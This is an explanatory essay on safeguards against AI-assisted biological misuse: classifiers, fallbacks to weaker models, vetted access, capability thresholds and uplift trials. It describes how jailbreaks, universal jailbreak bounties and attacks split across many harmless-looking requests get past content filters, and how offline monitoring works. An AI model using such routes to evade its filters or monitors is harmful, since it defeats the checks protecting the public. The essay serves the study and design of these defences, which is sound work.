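# Vetted access for scientists and content filters as safeguards on AI biology capability

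## What is being guarded, and against whom?

Dual-use biology is knowledge or work that serves medicine and research but could also help someone cause harm. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gives two examples. Scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it is meant to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work in which scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In both cases the dangerous step is part of the useful work, so a stranger who saw only a question about that step could not tell its purpose.

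Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, have absorbed a good deal of this biology from papers, books and online discussions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists answering within their own areas scored 22.1%. Such a model can help a researcher working on a treatment, and it could also help someone who wants a weapon. The ability a person gains from a model, beyond what they could do without it, is called uplift.

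Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for singling out biology. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered some of the material barriers that used to protect the public. Anthropic still considers the danger low-probability but high-impact.

One safeguard is the content filter, which allows or blocks requests and answers based on their content, usually with a smaller AI system called a classifier. A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Some developers use a fallback, which passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries in this way when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and it accepted the false positives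 because misuse could be catastrophic. Its successor, Fable 5.2, still blocks most biology research tasks and hands them to an older model, Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A filter that relies on content alone treats a vaccine laboratory and a would-be poisoner the same way if they send the same request.

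Trusted access loosens content filters for people or organisations that the developer has approved after checking their identity, institution, purpose and controls. The approved scope is the set of uses that the organisation declared and for which the developer granted access. Because the filters block fewer requests, the developer relies more on offline monitoring, which analyses stored traffic after the event and across many conversations. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) already described exemptions from some classifier actions for vetted customers. By November 2026, Anthropic had separated general and vetted access into two products. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents them as one underlying model, which anyone can use as Fable, with strong safeguards, and which organisations must apply to use as Mythos.

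### Who might misuse a model

In this debate, a novice is someone with a basic technical education and little or no laboratory practice. The internet already offers novices plenty of material, but much of it is contradictory, and a web page cannot answer questions when an experiment goes wrong. A model could point to reliable sources and help with each problem as it arises. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that most of the risk comes from this kind of help, given over long periods and repeated exchanges, and much less from single facts anyone can look up. A filter therefore has many chances to catch a novice. Vetting matters only indirectly, because a novice has no laboratory or employer to cite and so stays on the filtered version of the model.

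A trained scientist acting alone needs less instruction than a novice and can do more with it. Experts can fit a model's suggestions into their own work, recognise wrong answers and ask precise follow-up questions, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The model might help most where the project falls outside the scientist's speciality. Because the scientist's questions look like ordinary professional ones, a filter can't block them without also blocking honest colleagues who ask the same things. An identity check may well approve the scientist, because the name, degree and employer are genuine. Someone who misuses legitimate access is an insider, and only the parts of trusted access that go beyond identity (the declared purpose, the approved scope and the monitoring) have much chance of exposing one.

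An organised group has money, time and people, but may lack one rare specialist. A sufficiently capable model could fill that role. Such a group can also keep looking for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's protections, so a filter is less dependable against it than against a lone beginner. Vetting has an advantage here because an application gives reviewers names and an institution to inspect, while a disguised question reveals very little. The group might instead turn to credential misuse, in which someone uses an account that the developer approved for another person, so the original check does not cover the actual user.

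States have their own scientists and laboratories, so a model would mainly save them time. Several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, according to the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment. Anthropic cites the assessment and argues that frontier models could accelerate these programs. A private company's identity check is weak protection against a government, which can draw on real institutes with real research. A filter at least withholds the newest capability from everyone outside the vetted-access program. But a hosted service's filter and vetting cover only that service, and a state can also turn to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and to biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules.

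The argument so far rests on what each actor would have to do, and public evidence about actual attempts is thin. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The broadcaster WDBO reported that unnamed actors had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, and that one request concerned making a virus more harmful. The cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), involved Fable or Mythos. This is consistent with the stricter safeguards having worked, but those two models were available for only part of the period, and the report can cover only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

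### The thresholds that trigger safeguards

Developers tie their strongest safeguards to capability thresholds, written descriptions of the abilities that would make ordinary protections inadequate. A model reached Anthropic's 2025 threshold, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the corresponding protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had reached the threshold. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, and the company could no longer rule out that it had. The real-time classifiers among these protections covered only biological weapons at first.

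In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a "High" level in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI has applied this level since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It too acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had this ability. Both companies therefore built their first serious biology safeguards around the threat from novices.

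Anthropic later split the question into two capability thresholds. A model has CB-1 capability if, in Anthropic's summary, it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, when it can functionally replace rare expert talent. The concern there is more a well-resourced team than a beginner. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so assessments from different months may be based on different wording.

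In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had CB-1 capability but did not cross CB-2, though it called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. It classified Mythos 5.1 the same way, and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger CB-2 either. The blogger thezvi agrees with the November decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

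The blogger thezvi quotes mixed results from the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. In one exercise, teams worked on a scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. thezvi complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed its mind. The complaint is fair, because a threshold based on this kind of expert judgement can shift without anyone deciding to change it.

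Anthropic treats Opus 5, the model that receives Fable's flagged biology requests, as having CB-1 capability itself. A blocked user therefore reaches a model that could help a novice if it had no safeguards of its own. The fallback withholds only the capability that Fable has beyond Opus 5, which seems likely to matter most to skilled people and organised teams, whether honest or not.

### What trials with novices have found

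Much of the case for guarding against novices comes from written exercises. In one set of trials, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the groups with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made fewer critical mistakes. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies, lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. It also lists a study of 57 novices on computer-based biology tasks, where those with access to models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without.

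A written plan does not ensure a result in the laboratory. To test whether AI models help novices with the practical work, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised controlled trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of these, 76 worked with the internet alone, and 77 also had frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols or technical guidance and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

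Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the study's main measure. Chance easily explains that difference. Cell culture came closest to showing an effect, with success rates of 68.8% in the model group and 55.3% in the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The model group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even where few people finished. In a post hoc analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that access to a language model multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an uncertainty range from 0.74, which would mean less success, to 2.62.

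Hong and colleagues suggest that models that do so well on tests helped so little because novices cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one and do not know what to ask next. The models often produced incorrect sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Participants who used them more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show the hand movements.

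The trial does not establish that models are harmless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were near 6%, which left the study only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether a novice could complete a whole project. More people than the researchers had expected also succeeded at cell culture without a model. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot, which had eight participants and used fairly basic protocols, everyone did surprisingly well with or without Claude.

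The laboratory trial's largest limitation is that it tested models from mid-2025, and no laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models appears to have been published. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview includes a virology protocol uplift trial and another based on a catastrophic biology scenario. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. It compared Beam with a rival model, Kimi K3, and involved no laboratory work. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. For now, developers are relying on written exercises, expert opinion and one underpowered laboratory trial of models they have since replaced to decide how strictly to guard their 2026 models.

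## How well can a content filter separate harmful from useful biology?

A developer controls how strict a content filter is through written rules, which define the biology to block, and a numerical threshold, which sets how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. A rule that is too broad blocks a whole field of research, while a threshold that is too low blocks scattered requests from all users.

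### From written rules to a block

For Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, Anthropic began by sorting uses of the model into three categories: prohibited, clearly permissible, and a middle category of uses that could be permissible but are relevant to its threat models. It calls the resulting set of rules a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the research paper behind the method, gives a simpler example for chemical weapons, in which explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications are harmless, while acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals is harmful. Dual-use biology mostly falls in Anthropic's middle category, so whether a virologist can use the model depends largely on how that category is treated.

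Next, a language model without safety training turns the rules into training examples by writing requests that span the constitution's categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues multiplied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and added harmless material collected from contractors so that the classifier would also learn from ordinary use. They then trained the classifier, itself a language model, on the labelled set. When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain without waiting for examples of real misuse.

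The 2025 design used two classifiers. One screened the request before the model answered, and the other scored the answer as the model produced it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer once that estimate exceeded the threshold. Because the system can't take back text a user has already seen, the outcome depends on the highest estimate at any point, and one false alarm is enough to cut off a long, harmless answer.

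The handling of a flagged request depends on the product. According to the system card for Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026), the company's web, desktop and mobile apps pass the request to the latest Opus model and notify the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason, unless they build a fallback or switch one on. A laboratory's automated analysis could therefore stop on a request that would get a weaker answer in the app.

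OpenAI described a related design in its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate websites and other software. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which sorts it into categories. "Weaponization" is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High risk dual use" is any help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification or propagation of a self-replicating biological agent, which OpenAI acknowledges can include work on vaccines and medicines. "Low risk dual use" is general explanation that would not directly enable anyone to carry out an experiment. The filter is a second layer of protection, since OpenAI also trained the model itself to refuse weaponization requests and to withhold detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics.

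### What moving the threshold does

A classifier might give every request a score between 0 and 1. Requests for weapons tend to score high and homework questions low, but the two groups overlap because a question about growing a virus uses much the same words whoever asks it. If the filter blocks only requests that score above 0.9, it lets through a harmful one that scored 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 blocks that request, but also every harmless one that scored between 0.5 and 0.9. False positives and false negatives can be reduced together only with a better classifier, one that pushes the two groups' scores further apart.

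Recall and precision measure how well a filter performs. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, so the false-negative rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

Developers can choose a filter's threshold by first limiting false positives or by first setting a minimum recall. Sharma and colleagues limited false positives. They tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that blocked the most attacks within those limits. They allowed up to 0.5 percentage points of extra blocking on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges, and 5% on single requests from it. They also allowed up to 5 percentage points of extra blocking on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. For its fast biology classifier, OpenAI chose a threshold that gave a recall of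 at least 0.95 and accepted the resulting precision.

Retraining a classifier to stop more attacks can also make it block more harmless questions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment that tested how quickly the company could respond to newly discovered attacks. After staff trained a classifier on machine-made variations of half of a collection of attacks, the success rate of attacks from the other half fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of biology questions it wrongly blocked in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These questions are much closer to a biologist's daily work than the average chatbot conversation is. Anthropic expected that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would reduce the increase.

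### Error rates in tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a very strict prototype, the first they tested with outsiders. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most harmful questions in a field. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, which ruled it out as a product.

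The researchers brought refusals down to about 1.74% of traffic by using a much longer list of permitted uses, recalibrated thresholds and more varied training data. A version built to block chemical weapons content stopped over 95% of machine-generated attack attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the researchers noted that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. The people who spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype never attacked the improved versions.

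A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a system with both a low refusal rate and extensive human testing. A first stage that needs very little computing scores every exchange using calculations the guarded model has already made, and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. A false positive in the first stage uses some computing time but does not lead to a refusal, so the developer can set a low threshold for flagging there. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Attackers spent over 1,700 hours on the system without finding a way to get all eight target questions answered in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. Experts working outside the reward programme had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though doing so took substantial effort and automated tools.

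The 0.05% figure covers everyone who used the service, most of whom were presumably not doing biology. If professional biology made up one conversation in a thousand, a filter could block half of it and still flag only 0.05% of all conversations. A low overall rate is therefore good evidence that the filter rarely interferes with ordinary users, but almost no evidence of how often it interferes with virologists.

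In 2025, before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested whether its classifiers would block biology prompts from three sources, or the model's answers to them. They blocked 64.6% of WMDP, a public set of questions that stands in for hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of the laboratory-troubleshooting questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. They blocked everything in an internal trial about planning a biological attack. Anthropic did not expect to reach 100% on the public sets, because their creators had left out the most dangerous material. It treated the virology result as a sign of good coverage, but the result could also mean that the filter would refuse a similar share of questions from virologists who need help with a failed experiment.

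In OpenAI's 2025 figures, the fast classifier had a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 in picking out biology from other conversations. Its false positives do little harm because they only send a conversation on for closer inspection. The reasoning model had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 in separating weaponization and risky dual-use content from other biology. It therefore missed about 16 of every 100 items it should have flagged, and about 35 of every 100 items it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI deliberately made this second test hard by including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline dual-use cases, all labelled by biology experts. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer errors. But much professional biology is borderline, so the low precision on such cases matters more to scientists than to the public.

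These numbers describe the filter around one product in July 2025 and may not hold for its successors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's overall approach to safety as similar to that for earlier models in the series. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports high refusal rates in jailbreak tests with biological prompts. OpenAI ran those tests on the model without its production classifiers, so the results measure the model's own refusals and cannot be compared with the 2025 recall figures for the filter.

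### The launch and rewrite of Fable 5's filter

Until June 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that this was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated virus, a simple virus used in gene therapy to carry genes into cells. Anthropic's most capable models did better than specialised protein models, even though they had not been trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a filter built around openly weapons-related questions would probably miss such a request.

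Anthropic therefore made Fable fall back to an older model, at that time Opus 4.8, on most requests related to biology and chemistry. It described the safeguards as overly broad and said it wanted to release the model soon. It later wrote that refining the filter first would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback of any kind. That figure combines biologists with programmers and all other users, so it has the same weakness as the refusal rates for all traffic.

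Researchers objected at once. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that they were especially angry that some of the downgrades would be invisible to users. According to the original system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the hidden measure applied to people developing frontier AI models, while the interventions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity were visible. Anthropic dropped the concealment within 48 hours. Biologists always knew when they had been moved to the weaker model, but this did not help them get their work done.

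The filter also caught elementary questions. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reported that harmless requests had set off the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task. One observer joked that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The joke is not a test result, but Anthropic's announcement of 7 August supports the general complaint. It said users would now see far fewer fallbacks on subjects including laboratory results, symptoms and educational biology.

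To make that change, the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution and describing harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks, and students could ask ordinary questions.

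Anthropic explains the remaining strictness with a diagram that orders requests from clearly benign, through very likely benign and dual-use, to clearly harmful. The filter blocks everything past a boundary that Anthropic sets within the benign range, some distance before dual-use content begins. The benign requests past that boundary form a safety margin. Anthropic considers them very low-risk but blocks them so that the filter still catches dual-use requests whose risk it slightly underestimates. The margin covered most of benign biology at launch, and the August update narrowed it but did not remove it.

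The filter still blocked Fable from answering requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Opus 5 now answered them instead. Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% reduction in fallbacks is compatible with this because the figure isn't broken down by user. If 100 requests fell back before the update, about 15 would do so afterwards, and many of those 15 could come from the same few laboratories. The change may have removed nearly every block for a student but hardly any for a toxicologist.

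The announcement gives no false-negative rate. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Raising the threshold alone would have let more harmful requests through. Anthropic instead rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which could have reduced false positives without increasing false negatives. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because "generally" could mean 99% or 85% of the time, and that difference matters a great deal at this level of capability.

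Later versions kept the same basic arrangement. In September Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic had also widened the safety margin, citing the new model's cybersecurity skills. For biology, Mythos 5.1 has "the same expanded safeguards" on dual-use research as Mythos 5, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by the vendor IntuitionLabs.

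### Which blocks better training can remove

A biologist whose request falls back cannot easily tell whether the classifier made a mistake or applied its rules correctly. If a question about a blood test falls back, the classifier has clearly made a mistake, because the rules allow the question. Developers know how to reduce such errors. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false positives, and that spelling out permitted uses was essential to avoiding unnecessary refusals. The fall from 44% to 1.74% and the August rewrite of Fable's rules both suggest that these methods work, and there is no obvious reason for them to stop working soon.

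Fable's rules include dual-use research among the things to block, so a perfect classifier would always block a vaccine researcher who asks how to grow a pathogen. That block is a false positive in the ordinary sense of the term. Under Anthropic's definition it is correct, because only blocks on content outside the classifier's scope count as false positives. A developer using this definition could therefore bring its published false-positive rate close to zero without improving the researcher's access.

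The developer can still redraw the rules. Experts who examine dual-use work in finer detail may find some of it safe enough to permit, much as Anthropic exempted clinical questions in August. This depends on the experts agreeing, and OpenAI lists as a remaining weakness of its own filter that specialists do not fully agree on which dual-use technologies a policy should restrict. OpenAI therefore errs on the side of caution and considers over-refusal the more likely result. More data cannot settle the disputed cases for the classifier, because experts would label the same example differently.

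Experts disagree about some requests, but they would all recognise others as both useful and dangerous. For these, any decision based on the text alone will be wrong for some of the people who ask. Asking people to explain their purpose adds little, since Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors already present dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The right decision depends on who is asking, and whether a developer can learn enough about that person to decide more accurately is a separate question.

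### Misuse spread over many conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect that a serious attempt to build a biological weapon with a model's help would take weeks or months, and Anthropic estimates that it would take dozens of queries. When the questions are openly dangerous, a longer project gives the filter more chances to block it. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which was roughly the best result in their tests. If every step needed a detailed answer and the steps were independent, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The researchers call their model illustrative, and it leaves out what a determined person could learn from failed attempts.

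Much of what a dangerous project requires is ordinary laboratory knowledge, and questions about it look harmless individually. If each of ten such requests had a 99% chance of being answered, all ten would be answered about 90% of the time. The danger in such a case comes from the combination of requests, which a classifier can't assess if it scores each one separately. Blocking the ordinary requests as well would bring back the filter that Fable 5 had at launch.

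In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI considers the risk that users could combine individually benign information from several sessions. It judged this risk to be low because novices had gained little from the model in a test. The participants, who had no biology background, took 60-minute quizzes about producing two dangerous agents, once with only ordinary search tools and once with ChatGPT agent as well. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one subject and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. The study had too few participants to detect anything but a large effect. An hour-long quiz is also weak evidence about how much the model would help with a project that lasts for months, and results from novices are weak evidence about trained scientists, who already know how to combine the information.

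Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report considers a similar threat, in which someone asks about seemingly benign topics that ultimately inform work on a weapon. The company thought this unlikely to succeed because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts, but the report gives no separate measurement of how often they do. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help from a model.

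Developers have responded by giving their systems more context. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate screening of requests with a classifier that scores each answer together with the request behind it. Attackers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the new design, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. That is about half the rate, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison. Even with the added context, the classifier scores a single exchange, which is a small part of a long project.

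OpenAI also uses a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from a user's different conversations. The GPT-6 Astra card reports tests of it on self-harm and violence, where typically no single message reveals harmful intent but the wider conversation can. Those results may not carry over to biology, where the warning signs are technical and resemble normal work. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users its systems have flagged as potentially high-risk, so the answer depends on the user as well as the content of the request.

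Other checks take place after the model has replied. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests, and offline monitoring can analyse these records more thoroughly than a classifier that must work in real time. But the records still need interpretation. A month of requests from a vaccine laboratory might cover growing, modifying and testing a pathogen, which would reasonably alarm a reviewer who did not know whose account it was.

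## Does the overlap of harmful and useful biology favour checking the user?

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, considers whether a model should answer a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Many immunologists have good reason to ask it, and a few other people might have bad ones. Because the text alone cannot settle the matter, he proposes that developers also ask for evidence about the user. The argument for doing so has five steps:

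1. Some requests that would help a person cause harm are identical to requests that scientists make in legitimate work.
2. A content filter works only from the request and the answer.
3. Among these identical requests, a filter therefore cannot separate harmful uses from legitimate ones. It can only allow them all or block them all.
4. A user's identity and purpose provide further information about whether that user is likely to cause harm.
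5. Access to the overlapping part of biology should therefore depend on identity and purpose.

The conclusion applies only to requests inside the overlap. It also does not establish how much a developer can learn about a user from a name, an employer and a stated purpose, and a small calculation shows how much depends on this.

### The argument in odds form

Odds compare the number of malicious users with the number of legitimate ones. A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should change those odds: it is the share of malicious users who would produce the evidence, divided by the share of legitimate users who would. With two pieces of evidence, the content of a request and the developer's approval, the calculation is:

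odds of malice after both checks = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the content × likelihood ratio of approval

If malicious and legitimate users are equally likely to send a request, its content ratio is 1 and the request doesn't change the odds that the user is malicious. Vetting lowers those odds if reviewers approve a smaller share of malicious users than of legitimate ones, which makes the vetting ratio less than 1.

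Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000,000 people use a model and 10 of them are malicious. Everyone sends the same request, so the content ratio is 1. The developer vets all of them and approves 60% of the legitimate users and 5% of the malicious ones. The number of malicious users with access falls from 10 to an average of 0.5. The approval ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.60, or one twelfth, so the odds that a person with access is malicious fall twelvefold, from about 1:100,000 to about 1:1,200,000. The developer also refuses about 400,000 legitimate users.

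The number of malicious users with access falls from 10 to 0.5 partly because vetting refuses so many people. A lottery that admitted 5% of all users would also leave 0.5 malicious users with access on average, but it would refuse 950,000 legitimate users and leave the odds that an admitted user is malicious unchanged. The twelvefold fall in those odds under vetting comes from information about the applicants.

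Now suppose half of the malicious users are insiders with genuine qualifications and employers, and reviewers approve them at the same 60% rate as their honest colleagues. On average, three of the five insiders and 0.25 of the five outsiders get access. The odds that an approved user is malicious fall by a factor of only about 1.8, and the developer still refuses 400,000 legitimate users.

| Invented scenario | Malicious users with access | Legitimate users with access | Odds of malice |
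|---|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 10 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 to 100,000 |
| Vetting, no insiders | 0.5 | about 600,000 | about 1 to 1,200,000 |
| Vetting, half of the malicious users are insiders | 3.25 | about 600,000 | about 1 to 185,000 |

Whether these results favour vetting depends on what the developer would do without it. If everyone would otherwise have access, vetting removes most of the malicious users, or two thirds of them in the insider case, but also excludes 400,000 honest ones. If a filter would otherwise block the request for everyone, as Fable's does with most professional biology, vetting gives access to 600,000 honest users and between 0.5 and 3.25 malicious ones.

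Where a filter already refuses a request, Wybitul considers verification a strict improvement, because a legitimate user can either accept the refusal as before or complete the check. He adds that safety need not suffer if the check deters the overwhelming majority of adversaries. This is a little too generous, since even the favourable version of the example lets in more malicious users than a complete block does. Where the model currently answers, Wybitul accepts that verification burdens honest users, but he thinks the burden is justified in pathogen biology. He estimates that a badly calibrated system that required verification for every pathogen question would affect only 0.85% of queries. Such a system would, however, affect nearly every query from a virologist.

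The odds also don't account for how much harm or good each person could do. On a simple accounting, access is worth granting if the total benefit to legitimate users exceeds the total harm from malicious ones. Without vetting, the example has about 100,000 legitimate users for each malicious one, so access is worthwhile only if the harm from helping one malicious user is less than about 100,000 times the benefit from helping one legitimate user. Vetting raises that limit to 1.2 million, or to about 185,000 if the example includes insiders. Nobody knows the actual ratio of harm to benefit for any real request. It may be far below all three limits for troubleshooting a common laboratory method, and above them for help with a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

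### How much of the dangerous biology overlaps

A benchmark from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, comes closest to mapping the overlap. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes its 542 prompts, which 15 specialists with doctorate-level expertise wrote by hand and then approved by consensus over three rounds. They put 249 in a highest-risk set that models should refuse for everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, and models should refuse these for the public but answer them for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some come close to risky topics, and models should always answer them.

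These proportions reflect how many prompts the specialists chose to write, so they don't measure how much of biology belongs in each set. The accompanying paper, *BioTIER* (2026), describes the highest-risk set as a tiny proportion of biomedical knowledge and recommends that developers also leave it out of training data. The exercise does suggest that experts can agree on a core of material to withhold from everyone, and on a second group of questions for which the right response depends on who is asking.

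SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. The share of prompts refused in the two restricted sets ranged from under 10% for the least cautious model to almost all for the most cautious. Nearly every model answered nearly every harmless prompt, and the lowest scorer answered 75%. The harmless prompts that cautious models refused were usually close to the boundary. While SecureBio was finishing the study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30% more of the restricted prompts, without refusing more of the harmless ones. SecureBio concludes that the trade-off between safety and usefulness is real but limited, and that developers can reduce it by defining the boundary better.

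That conclusion is sound for students, doctors and most of the public. It is less reassuring for working scientists because the benchmark treats every user as unverified and gives models credit for refusing dual-use prompts. Refusing a vaccine researcher who had a good reason to send such a prompt would therefore count as correct. Although the benchmark shows that models can separate dangerous biology from harmless biology fairly well, it cannot show whether they can separate dangerous uses of dual-use biology from beneficial ones, and the argument for checking users concerns only that second ability.

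Counting requests may also be the wrong way to measure the overlap. A harmful project needs several steps to succeed, and a filter that blocks one of them for everyone could be enough to stop it, even if the other steps are ordinary. This requires a step that no honest scientist needs and that the person cannot manage without the model. If honest researchers need every step, a filter cannot stop the project without also stopping their research.

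Wybitul proposes that experts break dangerous work into components and restrict each one according to how often it serves harmful and harmless ends. He concedes, however, that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of components that harmless work also needs. He takes some encouragement from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list precursors as well as finished weapons. The comparison only partly helps with biology, because a precursor is a particular substance that someone has to obtain, while a laboratory technique is knowledge that hundreds of unrelated projects may share.

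The overlap also depends on whom the developer is trying to stop. In May 2025, when Anthropic was mainly worried about novices, it told Time that it wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses rather than block them all (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). By the launch of Fable 5 it was also guarding against skilled groups, whose questions look much more like ordinary research. The case for checking users therefore grew stronger as the models became useful to experts, and it would weaken again if developers decided that novices were the only serious threat.

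### What the text can reveal

A filter can also use the rest of a conversation, or the user's earlier ones. Wybitul replies that all of this comes from the user, who can easily invent a laboratory or a research purpose. An identity document or an institution's confirmation is harder to fake.

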